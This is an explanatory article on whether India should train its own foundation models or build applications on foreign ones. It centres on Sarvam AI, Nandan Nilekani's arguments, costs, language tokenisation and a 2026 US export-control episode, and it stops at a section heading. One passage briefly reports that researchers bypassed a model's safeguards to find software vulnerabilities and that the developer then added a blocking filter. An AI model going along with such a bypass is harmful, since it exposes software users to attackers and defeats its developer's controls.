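# Sarvam AI and the debate over whether India should build foundation models

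## What is India choosing between, and where does Sarvam AI come in?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Large language models (LLMs), the kind that work with text, power ChatGPT and similar products. Since 2023, Indian technologists, investors and officials have argued over whether the country should train foundation models itself or focus on applications that run on foreign ones. Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys co-founder who led the creation of India's Aadhaar identity system, is the best-known advocate of putting applications first. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup that trained its main models using government-subsidised computing, has become the test case for training models in India.

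Anyone making an AI service has more options than the usual "build or apply", and it helps to follow one service through them.

### One farm helpline, four ways to make it

A phone line could advise farmers in Marathi, the main language of the western state of Maharashtra. If a farmer asked why their cotton leaves were curling, software would turn the speech into text, an LLM would write an answer, and more software would read it aloud. India already has similar services. Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025) describes Kisan e-Mitra, a virtual assistant that helps farmers use government schemes, and Sarvam's *Announcing Series B* (2026) reports that the company's voice agents collected data from 17 million farmers for the agriculture ministry. The dispute is about the LLM that would write the phone line's answers.

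The quickest way to get an LLM is to call a foreign company's model over the internet. The helpline sends each question to a company such as OpenAI or Google and pays by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. This takes no training data, and an ordinary software team can do it. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam, at its developer conference in July 2026, listed prices per million tokens of $4.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and $9 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. If one call to the helpline uses 2,000 tokens, a million calls cost between $9,000 and $18,000 for the LLM alone. The cost also depends on the language, because a system for splitting text that suits English may break a Marathi word into many tokens, and the helpline pays for every one. In a post about its own models, Sarvam measures this as the average number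 of tokens per word.

The helpline can do little more than reword the instructions it sends. The provider can raise the price, alter the model or retire it, and the provider's government can also intervene. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control order against models from Anthropic, the American company behind Claude. The order boosted funding for sovereign AI, according to a report by the data firm Tracxn, covered in *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026). Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run or keep using without another country's permission, though speakers differ on which of these they mean.

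An Indian supplier can switch a model off too. Sarvam has withdrawn an older model, Sarvam-M, from its online service and told users to move to a newer one. But anyone who had downloaded Sarvam-M could keep using it, because it is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights and run them on their own machines. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and its size in "parameters" is a count of them.

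The second way is to host an open-weight model in India. The team still needs no training data, but it does need engineers who can keep the model running fast for many callers at once, and processors (GPUs), which cost money even when no farmers call. A compressed version of Sarvam's latest model fits on one Nvidia card with 96 gigabytes of memory, as Kanchwala noted in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. The Press Information Bureau gives a subsidised rate of ₹65 an hour for GPUs under the government's AI programme. At that rate, running one all year costs about ₹570,000, though a busy helpline would want several. Nobody can take back the downloaded copy, but the original developer can stop publishing new versions, and the model's Marathi is only as good as that developer made it.

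If the Marathi is poor, or the model knows little about cotton, the team can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to suit a language, subject or task. Sarvam made Sarvam-M this way. The company describes starting with "an open pre-trained model" and first applying supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. It then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems that a program can mark and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. AIKosh's *sarvamM*, the model's card on the government's platform for datasets and models, reports an average gain of 20% over the original model on Indian-language benchmarks.

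Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch, and for the helpline most of the work would be collecting real Marathi questions about crops and getting people who know farming to write or check the answers. Existing public datasets may not help much, because Sarvam found most of them full of easy, repetitive prompts when it trained its later models. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also notes that some Indian languages have little written text or no consistent spelling. The team owns what it adds and can keep changing it, but it inherits the first developer's choices about the model's training text and how the model splits words, which are expensive to undo.

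The fourth way is to train a model from scratch, without starting from anyone else's weights. No one would do this for a single helpline. Sarvam trained one of its two main models on 16 trillion tokens and the other on 12 trillion. The data included code, web pages, mathematics, specialist texts and multilingual material, and a substantial share of the effort went to the ten most-spoken Indian languages. Sarvam used 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to Business Today, an Indian business magazine. Pratyush Kumar, one of the founders, told the magazine that 30 to 40 people worked on the models and that about 15 formed the core group for LLMs. Those 15 had to know how to prepare the data, design the network, keep a long training run stable and then do all the work that fine-tuning involves.

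In return, the developer chooses the training data and how the model splits Marathi words into tokens, but it still isn't completely independent. Sarvam trained on American chips, and NVIDIA engineers write that it also used their company's software. Vivek Raghavan, the other founder, told Business Today that in chips "we are not in that race today" and that India will have to import them. When Sarvam tested its models in Indian languages, it used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to write reference answers and Google's Gemini 3 to judge the models' answers.

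These approaches can be combined or used in sequence. The helpline could use Indian software for the speech and a foreign LLM for the answers, or start by calling a model and move to a hosted one when the bills grow. "Building" can also mean making models of very different sizes. A government white paper by two policy staff, Jain and Thakur, lists Indian models with as few as half a billion parameters alongside one planned at 120 billion. It describes large and small models as complementary, with smaller ones for agriculture or health developed and fine-tuned on top of a large general model. Sarvam does nearly all of this work. It has trained models from scratch and fine-tuned a foreign one, it hosts other developers' open-weight models in India, and it sells finished voice agents. People disagree about how far along this range, from calling existing models to training new ones, India should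 commit its public money and its few experienced model builders.

### From the IndiaAI Mission to twelve chosen builders

The government has funded several points along this range. In March 2024 the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years (a crore is ten million, so about $1.25 billion). The Press Information Bureau lists seven parts, including subsidised computing, shared datasets, student training and finance for startups. One part pays for foundation models and another for applications in fields such as farming and health. The mission had approved thirty of these applications by July 2025. Computing is the largest known item, at ₹4,563.36 crore, or 44% of the budget, according to Jain and Thakur. That money can help either camp, since people who fine-tune or host models also need GPUs. By December 2025 the mission had arranged for more than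 38,000 GPUs, against an initial target of 10,000.

Foundation models became a central issue in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a leading LLM that it had built for far less than its international competitors were spending. Ten days later, India's IT ministry called for proposals to build foundation models. Officials had probably prepared much of the funding scheme beforehand, since ten days is very little time to design one. Still, *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* reports that several Indian AI leaders took inspiration from DeepSeek. This is understandable, because the usual objection to an Indian model was the cost, and DeepSeek had reduced it.

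The article reports 67 proposals in response. Jain and Thakur count 506 by April 2025; the smaller number may be an early tally. That month the government first chose Sarvam, to build a 70-billion-parameter multilingual model that could reason and handle speech. It chose three more startups in the same phase. Soket AI planned a model with 120 billion parameters, Gan AI one with 70 billion, and Gnani AI one with 14 billion and an emphasis on voice.

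In September 2025 the ministry added eight more, bringing the total to twelve. The new entrants included BharatGen (a consortium led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay), the analytics company Fractal, and a research lab of the IT services firm Tech Mahindra. Their projects ranged from general multilingual models to systems for science and medical reasoning. According to Business Today, five of the twelve, including Sarvam, showed models at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Sarvam was the first of the twelve and has drawn most of the attention.

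### Sarvam's founders, money and models

Raghavan and Kumar founded Sarvam AI in 2023. Like Nilekani, Raghavan had worked on Aadhaar. He was chief product manager at the authority that runs it and designed the biometric side. Kumar teaches as an adjunct at IIT Madras and had co-founded AI4Bharat, an open-source effort to improve AI for Indian languages. Both say India should be able to make this technology and not only buy it.

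For its first two years or so, Sarvam was small for an AI company. It raised $41 million in December 2023 in a round led by the venture firm Lightspeed, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI Firm Sarvam Turns Unicorn After USD 234M Series B Funding*. When it launched its main models in February 2026, it had raised a little over $50 million in total and was last valued at about $200 million, according to ThePrint's *Sarvam unveils India-specific AI models as New Delhi pushes 'sovereign' tech play* (2026), while OpenAI was valued at $500 billion.

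Four months later, on 15 June 2026, Sarvam announced $234 million, the first part of a planned $300 million round, at a valuation of $1.5 billion. HCLTech, one of India's big IT services companies, led the round with $150 million. In August the chipmaker Nvidia joined in a $75 million extension, as Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor*. Those announcements total $309 million, while Tracxn counts $345 million for the year, according to Das. On either figure, Sarvam received most of the $399 million that Tracxn says investors put into Indian-language AI companies in 2026.

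Sarvam has moved along the range with its models. In October 2024 it released Sarvam 1, which had 2 billion parameters, according to TechCrunch's *Indian AI lab Sarvam's new models are a major bet*. Sarvam-M followed on 23 May 2025 with 23.6 billion. It was built from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Base-2503, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, according to the model card published by NVIDIA (2025). The card on AIKosh also describes it as "built on Mistral-Small".

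Sarvam-M was separate from the Indian model that the government had picked Sarvam to build, though the two were easy to confuse because Sarvam-M came out a month after the selection. Three days before the release, Sarvam's *Building a Sovereign AI Ecosystem for India* (2025) had explained that the models made with the mission's support would be trained from scratch and open-sourced, and that the company would release other work along the way, including fine-tuned models.

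Sarvam launched the models made with that support, Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B, at the New Delhi summit on 18 February 2026. They have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, so neither is the 70-billion-parameter model originally planned. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks, or "experts", and send each token through only a few of them to keep the computing per token low. Sarvam-30B uses about 2.4 billion parameters per token and Sarvam-105B about 10 billion. Anyone can download the weights under the permissive Apache licence.

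Sarvam states that it trained both models from scratch, entirely in India, on computing from the mission. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), from a firm that tests AI models, agrees and contrasts them with Sarvam-M. "From scratch" describes the weights, but Kumar made a broader claim at the launch. Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026) quotes Kumar as saying: "Everything that Sarvam has built is from scratch, with no data dependency." But according to Sarvam's own technical post, the company took prompts for the fine-tuning stage from open datasets and produced the answers itself.

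On 22 November 2026 Sarvam released Sarvam-105B-1711, an updated version of its larger model, again with open weights. At the July conference Kumar had announced a model of more than a trillion parameters, trained from scratch in India and aimed at coding, cybersecurity and scientific research. He said it should arrive within six months, which means by the end of January 2027. As of early December 2026 Sarvam had not released it.

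## Why does Nandan Nilekani say India should build applications first?

Nandan Nilekani's view carries weight largely because of Aadhaar. He is one of the few people anywhere who have brought a technology to nearly a whole country's population. The businessman Harsh Goenka cited Nilekani's time at Aadhaar as a precedent when he suggested that Tata group chairman N Chandrasekaran should lead India's AI push, according to Business Today's *N Chandrasekaran for India's AI push?* (2026).

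Nilekani also has a business interest in the answer. Infosys, which he chairs, makes much of its money fitting other companies' technology into its clients' businesses. At the Bloomberg New Economy Forum in October 2026, he said AI would bring more work to companies like Infosys (IANS, *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered*, 2026). His interest is a reason to check his premises, though it doesn't make them false.

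### What he has said since 2024

In May 2024 Nilekani said in Bengaluru that "we are not in the arms race to build the next LLM" and that people with capital could do that, according to Inc42's *India Needs To Prioritise Citizen-First AI Models, Says Nandan Nilekani*. He was speaking at an event hosted by the EkStep Foundation, a non-profit he backs. BloombergQuint's *UPI Moment For Compute, An Indian Fintech LLM, Sarvam's First Demo* reports that Pratyush Kumar demonstrated Sarvam's chatbot tools on the same stage, and that Nilekani had also backed AI4Bharat, where Kumar had worked. Three months later, at Sarvam's product launch, Nilekani said he was "very bullish on what Sarvam has built", according to The Hindu's *Frugal engineering can make AI cost-effective for India*.

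Nilekani made his best-known remark in October 2024, at a Bengaluru summit held by Meta, which had an obvious interest in Indians building on its open-weight Llama models. He said India's goal should not be to build one more LLM: "Let the big boys in ...". That December he told reporters, "Foundation models are not the best use of your money," and said that if India had $50 billion, it should spend it on computing, infrastructure and an AI cloud, according to Business Today's *'If India has $50 billion to spend...'* (2024).

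By 2026 Nilekani was talking less about what models cost and more about getting people to use them. In February, on stage with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the New Delhi summit, he called progress in foundation models impressive but said that "diffusion is a different ball game", as quoted in Voice&Data's *AI Impact Summit*. In August, at the National Council of Applied Economic Research's India Policy Forum, he argued that models, chips and data centres eventually become commodities and that the value then moves to applications. IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026) reports that he also said there that India can be the "AI use-case capital of the world", a phrase he was already using in 2024.

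Nilekani's advice has hardly changed in two and a half years, but his reasons have. In 2024 he wanted India's money to go into computing, while in 2026 he listed chips and data centres among the things that lose their value. These positions can be reconciled, since a country can still need plenty of a commodity, as it does with electricity. But if computing is about to become cheap and plentiful, $50 billion is a lot to spend on it early.

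### Small models taught by large ones

Nilekani supports training small models, though people often report him as being against training models at all. At the Meta summit he also said that India would use the large models to create synthetic data and then train small language models quickly. For the cotton helpline, a team might have a large model write thousands of farmers' questions and answers in Marathi, ask agronomists to throw out the bad ones, and train a small model on the rest. The small model could answer few questions outside farming, but it would cost far less to run.

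Nilekani cares a great deal about running costs, and said in April 2025 that AI would need to cost about ₹1 per inference (that is, per answer) to work at scale. Webjosh's *AI turning out harder to implement at scale than thought* notes that only models with few parameters are that cheap. Kumar had named almost the same target, ₹1 per transaction, at the May 2024 event.

Nilekani also doesn't seem to object to training models from scratch. The products he praised in August 2024 included a two-billion-parameter model that Sarvam had trained from scratch on 4 trillion tokens, according to the company's *Sarvam Launches Revolutionary Full-Stack Generative AI Platform for India* (2024). The same announcement lists "small, efficient AI models" as one of the four things India needs, so at that point he and Sarvam more or less agreed. He objects to spending scarce money on a large general-purpose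 model, and Sarvam has since built one and announced another ten times the size.

The weakness of this recipe is that it needs a large model as the teacher. India can make small models this way only as long as the companies that build large ones keep making them available, either as a service or as a download.

### Does a competitive model cost billions?

In June 2023 the investor Rajan Anandan asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether a small team of Indian engineers with $10 million could build something substantial in AI. "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models," Altman replied, adding that it was their job to try anyway. Kamble (2026) retells the exchange in *The Efficiency Heresy* and contrasts it with DeepSeek, which released its R1 model nineteen months later.

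DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it turned into R1, estimates that the training run cost about $5.6 million. That is well within Anandan's budget, but it covers only GPU rental for one successful run, at an assumed $2 per GPU per hour. It leaves out the earlier research and experiments and the further training that produced R1. A company also needs a cluster of 2,048 GPUs and people who know how to use it before it can start. Altman was probably right about a team with nothing but $10 million, but he was wrong if he meant that only companies with OpenAI's budget could compete.

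Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, argued against Nilekani the week R1 came out. He wrote that India was making a mistake he had made himself by assuming that training models must be exorbitantly expensive. He called Nilekani "awesome" but said he was wrong to push Indians to ignore model training and only build on existing models, because it was "essential to do both." NDTV's *Indian-Origin CEO Criticises "Awesome" Nandan Nilekani's "Wrong" Stance On AI* (2025) also reports that he pointed to India's space agency, which Elon Musk admires for doing great things without excessive spending. "Ignore" is unfair given what Nilekani had said about small models, but Srinivas's point about cost was good.

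Naveen Ashish, guest faculty in computer science at Berkeley, and Jaijit Bhattacharya, president of the Centre for Digital Economy Policy Research, discuss the engineering in Outlook Business' *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*. Some of their examples make training from scratch cheaper. An ordinary LLM compares every word in a text with every other word, while "sparse attention" saves computing by comparing only the relevant ones. They also cite Lion, a training algorithm that gets a good result with less computing than the usual one.

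Their other examples support Nilekani's position more than their own. Structured pruning removes redundant parts from an already trained model. Q-LoRA is a cheap way to fine-tune a large existing model. In knowledge distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher", which is close to what Nilekani proposed at the Meta summit. A reader could accept all three examples and conclude that India should let others pay to train the large models.

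Sarvam has since provided better evidence than either side had in 2025. It trained Sarvam-105B with a small team and says the model reasons about as well as DeepSeek R1, according to India Science and Technology's *Sarvam AI Unveils Indigenous Multilingual Foundation Models at India AI Impact Summit*. If so, India matched a leading model from thirteen months earlier without spending billions. Nilekani's figure holds for competing with the most advanced models, which Sarvam has not done, but it is far too high for building a capable model some way behind them.

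### Do models become commodities?

DeepSeek's release of R1 made an Indian model look affordable, but also less necessary, because anyone could download R1. A commentator took the second view in NDTV's *DeepSeek Shows Why Nandan Nilekani Is Right*, warning that Indian model builders would have trouble with capital and scale.

Buyers can get much the same commodity from several sellers, so no seller can charge much or dictate terms. This has largely become true of everyday models. At the prices Sarvam listed in July 2026 for OpenAI's and Google's cheaper models, a 2,000-token helpline call costs between about 80 paise and ₹1.60, at ₹90 to the dollar. That is roughly Nilekani's one-rupee target, and foreign companies reached it without any Indian model. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are only some months behind the best closed ones.

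The commodity argument is weaker for the most powerful models. Shaastra's *Why AI is thinking small* (2026) recounts how a US order in June 2026 cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It is harder to cut a country off from a true commodity, because the country can buy from another seller. Nilekani said that October that "you cannot bottle this technology", four months after the US had restricted access to some of it. The magazine also finds that large models are getting more expensive to run, which weakens the idea that they are becoming a cheap utility but supports his preference for small ones.

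How much this matters depends on the use. Few callers would notice if a farm helpline switched to a slightly weaker model, but a bank defending itself against attackers with the strongest model might be more concerned about switching.

### Will the money be in applications?

Nilekani predicts that infrastructure will "eventually" be commoditised and that value will shift to applications. He gives no date, so the prediction can't be proved wrong by any particular year, and as of late 2026 it has not clearly come true. In a 2025 paper that ThePrint describes, NVIDIA researchers compared a $5.6 billion market for LLM-driven services in 2024 with $57 billion of investment in cloud infrastructure. If infrastructure builders have overspent, application companies may get cheap computing. The gap may also mean that customers don't yet want the applications very much.

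Some evidence supports the gloomier reading. Outlook Business' *India Should Not Rely on Western Foundational Models* reports that a speaker at a Confederation of Indian Industry meeting, drawing on the experience of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), said 90% of AI use cases are not financially viable for clients. Nilekani himself said in April 2025 that AI was proving "far more difficult than we thought" to make useful at scale, and that the public sector was the hardest place to do it. He takes this as a reason to put more effort into applications, though it also suggests that they are not the easy option.

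TCS has bet on applications. Its head of AI, Sivaraman Ganesan, said in Outlook Business' *AI Will Help TCS Create More Intellectual Property, Says Sivaraman Ganesan* that the company was not looking at building a foundation model, though it might if a need arose. Chandrasekaran, who chairs both TCS and the Tata group, told the February 2026 summit that Tata was building a platform from Indian data "on top of the foundational models", according to the text published by Tata Group. But in June 2026 he urged India to own critical intellectual property and create platforms that others build on, as quoted in *Build, Don't Borrow* (2026), so he is not a straightforward ally of Nilekani's. The IT services industry is split, since HCLTech led Sarvam's funding round that same month.

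### Is India unusually good at rollout?

Nilekani bases his argument on India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems such as Aadhaar and the payments network UPI on which government and private companies build their services. He says AI will spread the same way, through Indian languages and voice, into farming, health and schools. This requires institutions, bargaining with incumbents and a lot of trust-building, all of which India has done before.

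This part of his argument has the best record behind it, though mostly in identity and payments. Results in AI are uneven. The government's own examples range from farm networks that have helped 1.8 million farmers across 12 states to a school pilot in 18 classrooms.

At the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2024, Manish Gupta, the director of Google Research India, cited Nilekani's own work on Aadhaar to argue against him. "He is not preaching what he practised," Gupta said, because Nilekani had started Aadhaar with foundations rather than use cases. The comparison is limited, though. No foreign company was offering India a ready-made identity system for a rupee a use, whereas several offer LLMs at about that price.

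A better objection is that being good at rolling out technology is no reason for India to avoid training models. Sarvam, for example, trains models and also runs voice agents for farmers. Nilekani's argument works only if India has too little money, computing power and talent to do both well.

### The finance ministry's version

India's finance ministry argues for that premise in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, chapter 14 of the 2025–26 Economic Survey, its annual review of the economy. The ministry writes that India has limited access to advanced computing and little money for large-scale training. It also describes power, finance and especially water, for which data centres compete with households and factories, as "binding constraints". Catching up with the leaders would carry "prohibitive fiscal costs", so the ministry prefers small models for particular sectors, which people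 can fine-tune easily and run on a phone or an ordinary computer.

They also built a simulation to see what limits computing capacity. It follows a group of data-centre operators through 40 quarters, with demand growing by 24% a year. The operators wait for finance at first, then wait for GPUs for most of the ten years. In another run, the economists made finance easier to get by cutting the return investors require from 15% to 10%, and raised demand growth to 32% a year. The operators get finance sooner and then wait for GPUs.

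This is bad news for both Nilekani's $50 billion plan and model builders. But the result depends partly on the economists' assumption that India's share of world GPU demand is fixed, at 4% in the first run and 6% in the second. They call the exercise a stress test rather than a forecast. In reality, the IndiaAI Mission has arranged for far more GPUs than it originally planned.

The economists disagree with Nilekani about how quickly India should adopt AI. He wants it to reach everyone as soon as possible, while they want a council to control the pace so that AI doesn't destroy jobs faster than the economy can replace them. They also worry more than he does about dependence. They write that "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all" and that relying on foreign multinationals would leave India exposed to shifts in geopolitics.

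Their view on skills is close to Srinivas's. They argue that much of what model builders know is "underground knowledge" that nobody writes down, so India should attract people who have worked on large models and have them train others. A footnote adds that the frontier efforts already under way in India "will definitely result in the acquisition of valuable process knowledge", which will carry over to the smaller models. This is a real concession, because if people learn the craft only by training large models, a country that wants good small ones has a reason to pay for at least a few large runs.

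The chapter objects to making foundation models the "centrepiece" of the strategy, but it does not tell the government to end such projects. They are only one part of the IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission. In November 2026, ten months after the finance ministry published the chapter, the government launched another family of foundation models under the mission, Chariot-1, from Chariot Artificial Intelligence, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

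## What do Sarvam's founders and other defenders say India would gain from its own models?

Defenders of Indian models argue that a country which only builds applications on foreign models can lose access to them, sends its data and money abroad, gets worse service in its own languages and never learns how the technology works. Few of them deny that India also needs applications. In June 2026, the US government gave them an example of how access can be lost.

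### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 11 June TCS announced a partnership to train 50,000 employees on Claude and set up a business unit for Anthropic's products. India was already Anthropic's second-largest market, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

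The next day the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

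The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the US government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models so that they can test them before release (Anthropic, 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*). The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's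 "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). None of these terms guarantees anything to a customer in India.

S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, raised the matter in Washington in late June and said US officials had told him that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*). Even if the United States keeps that assurance, it could still withhold a new model from the start. Krishnan also said the Americans were considering a review of models before release.

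The direct harm to India was probably small. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so hardly any company could have come to depend on it, and TCS staff could still use Anthropic's other models. But the precedent alarmed Indian technologists.

### Four reactions

Pratyush Kumar wrote that users "should not confuse access with ownership". He predicted that countries would restrict the most advanced systems even as general-purpose AI became widely available. Business Today (2026) also quotes him defining sovereign AI as the ability of countries and companies to "use and improve AI systems within their own perimeters".

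Mohandas Pai, a technology investor and former chief financial officer of Infosys, called for a fund of ₹50,000 crore (about $5 billion) a year. He also wanted credit guarantees of ₹200,000 crore for cloud infrastructure, hardware and semiconductors. The fund alone would be roughly 24 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget, which averages about ₹2,070 crore a year.

Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, was just as alarmed but wanted a much cheaper response. In a post that *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.'s Call for Sovereign AI* (Bhushan, 2026) quotes at length, he urged the government to get Indian organisations using smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese. "Why pay money to people who don't even want to sell to you?" he asked. He estimated that entering the frontier race would cost more than $100 billion and said India could not get enough GPUs even if it found the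 money. He said he would not ask the government for tens of billions because "the money has far better uses".

Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Lightspeed, replied to Pai that talent, computing and execution were bigger constraints than money. He estimated that training a frontier model costs between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars, and said AI companies had usually raised more as their products caught on, according to *As Anthropic suspends access to new models, India debates its AI future* (2026). Mohapatra has an interest in the debate because he led Lightspeed's 2023 investment in Sarvam, as Malik notes in *Money Alone Won't Fix India's AI Talent Flight*. The low end of his cost estimate is about what Sarvam raised in 2026.

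Vembu and Mohapatra seem to be estimating different costs. A few billion dollars might pay for one very good model, but staying at the frontier means paying for a better one every few months and for the data centres to run it.

### Would an Indian model have helped?

The suspension shows that closed models run from abroad are risky, but not that India must train its own. An open-weight model hosted in India would also have kept working. It would even meet Kumar's definition of sovereignty, because a bank that downloads a French or Chinese model, runs it in Mumbai and fine-tunes it on its records is using and improving AI within its own perimeter.

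Sarvam's models would have been little help to anyone who needed Fable 5, since they are far less capable. Users who didn't need that much capability could still use Anthropic's older models. Bhushan's article gives companies the more practical advice to treat models as interchangeable and to combine open-weight models they can run themselves with closed ones where those are clearly better.

Hosting has limits too. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Krishnan got his assurance at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led effort to build AI supply chains without China. India may find it awkward to belong to that group while running its banks on Chinese models. Developers can also stop releasing new versions, and a model that was good in 2026 might be of little use by 2028. India would then need people who could train a replacement, so the argument about access is largely an argument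 about skill.

Rohit Yadav thinks the size of India's market protects it better. *The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026) argues that no global AI company can ignore India and that chasing the frontier would pull money away from the country's strengths. Market size probably does give India leverage over companies. But Anthropic wanted Indian customers and had just signed up one of the biggest, and the US government stopped it anyway. Krishnan's assurance is the best evidence that India also has some influence in Washington.

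### Cotton, cloth and data

Vivek Raghavan makes an economic argument that would apply even if no government cut off access to AI. He warned at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that India could become a "digital colony", according to Asianet Newsable. He developed the idea at the Bengaluru Tech Summit on 17 November. When Indians question a foreign AI system, he said, their data leaves the country and helps train the model, which gets better and attracts more users. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, just as India once exported cotton and imported cloth. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that he was therefore not proud that India was the largest user of ChatGPT.

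Yadav cites a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States.

But unlike a bale of cotton, which a mill can spin only once, India's data is still there after a foreign company copies it, and Indian developers can train on it too if they can get it. Also, not every question becomes training data. OpenAI, for example, does not by default train on what businesses send through its paid interface, so the cotton helpline's questions would normally stay out of its models. They would still pass through foreign computers, and Anthropic requires customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse.

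A company can also keep its data in India by running a foreign open-weight model in an Indian data centre. On the day of Raghavan's speech, Sarvam opened a service that offers its own and other developers' models, and it promotes the service as a way to run models on GPUs in India.

The comparison with cloth is the stronger part of the analogy. Raghavan's deeper complaint is that other countries do the skilled, profitable work, and he and Nilekani disagree about where the profits will be. If models become commodities, importing them is no worse than importing crude oil to make plastics. But if a few companies keep control of the best models, they can charge Indian businesses as much as those businesses can afford. An Indian model could hold prices down just by being a credible alternative, though so could a free Chinese one.

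### What Marathi costs

A tokeniser is software that splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers usually build one by starting with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur most often in a large sample. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in Indian languages remain split into several.

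The English word "cotton" takes six bytes and is usually a single token. The Marathi word, कापूस, has five characters, and each takes three bytes in the standard encoding. A tokeniser that has learned no Marathi could split the word into as many as fifteen tokens.

Real tokenisers were never quite that bad, and they have improved a lot. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for a short greeting in twenty languages. Its previous tokeniser needed 27 tokens in English and 96 in Marathi, about 3.6 times as many. The new one needed 24 in English and 33 in Marathi, about 1.4 times as many.

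If the farm helpline's 80-paise call to GPT-5.4 Mini was in English, the same call in Marathi would cost nearly ₹2.90 with the older ratio, almost three times Nilekani's one-rupee target. With the newer ratio, it would cost about ₹1.10. So a foreign company removed most of the extra cost before Sarvam had released either of its main models.

Foreign models have become better at Marathi, as well as cheaper to use in it. Raghavan said in November that they "have become better in Indian languages", though he maintained that AI for India has to be native to those languages. Sarvam's own testing indirectly supports his concession, since the company would hardly have relied on Anthropic's and Google's models in its Indian-language tests if it thought they were poor at those languages.

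The language argument is stronger for speech. Raghavan said that about 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language, and hundreds of millions of Indians still have basic phones, on which speaking is the easiest way to use AI. India has 22 officially recognised languages and, according to Business Standard, 6,000 dialects. If a helpline's speech recognition software gets a farmer's dialect wrong, the helpline will fail however good its LLM is. But that software is separate from the LLM, so a team can build it in India and still send the text to any LLM.

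The claim is also strong for languages with few speakers or little written text, which foreign companies have less reason to serve. An Indian developer could do a great deal of good in these languages if it made the effort. But Sarvam has concentrated on the ten most-spoken languages, which are probably also the ones in which foreign companies can most easily improve their models.

### Learning by training

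Raghavan calls AI a "core technology" that India must understand at a fundamental level. In a 2025 column for Business Today, he wrote that "strategic autonomy demands a focus on developing local talent". On this view, Sarvam-105B will soon be out of date but was worth building partly because the people who made it will still know how to make another.

This is the defenders' best argument. Hosting an open-weight model largely answers only the other three. A team can download a model's weights, but it can't learn from them how the developer chose the data or which experiments failed. Even India's finance ministry accepts that people learn such things mainly by doing.

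India could lose much of what it has gained if a few people left for well-paid jobs abroad, because Sarvam's core LLM group numbered about 15. Malik describes Indian founders and students moving to the United States to be closer to customers and capital, and Mohapatra admits that building from India is "a tough journey". But Kumar said in June that Sarvam was attracting researchers with frontier experience, though he was also opening an office in San Francisco.

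The goal of building skill doesn't settle how many models India should train or how big they should be. Engineers can learn much of the craft by training a 30-billion-parameter model, which costs far less than training one with a trillion. Some problems, such as keeping many more GPUs working together, appear only at the larger size, and a country that wants to compete at the frontier would eventually have to face them. If a country wants good models some way behind the frontier, a steady series of medium-sized runs might be better value than one enormous run, with the results published so that other Indian teams can learn from them.

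### What kind of company is Sarvam?

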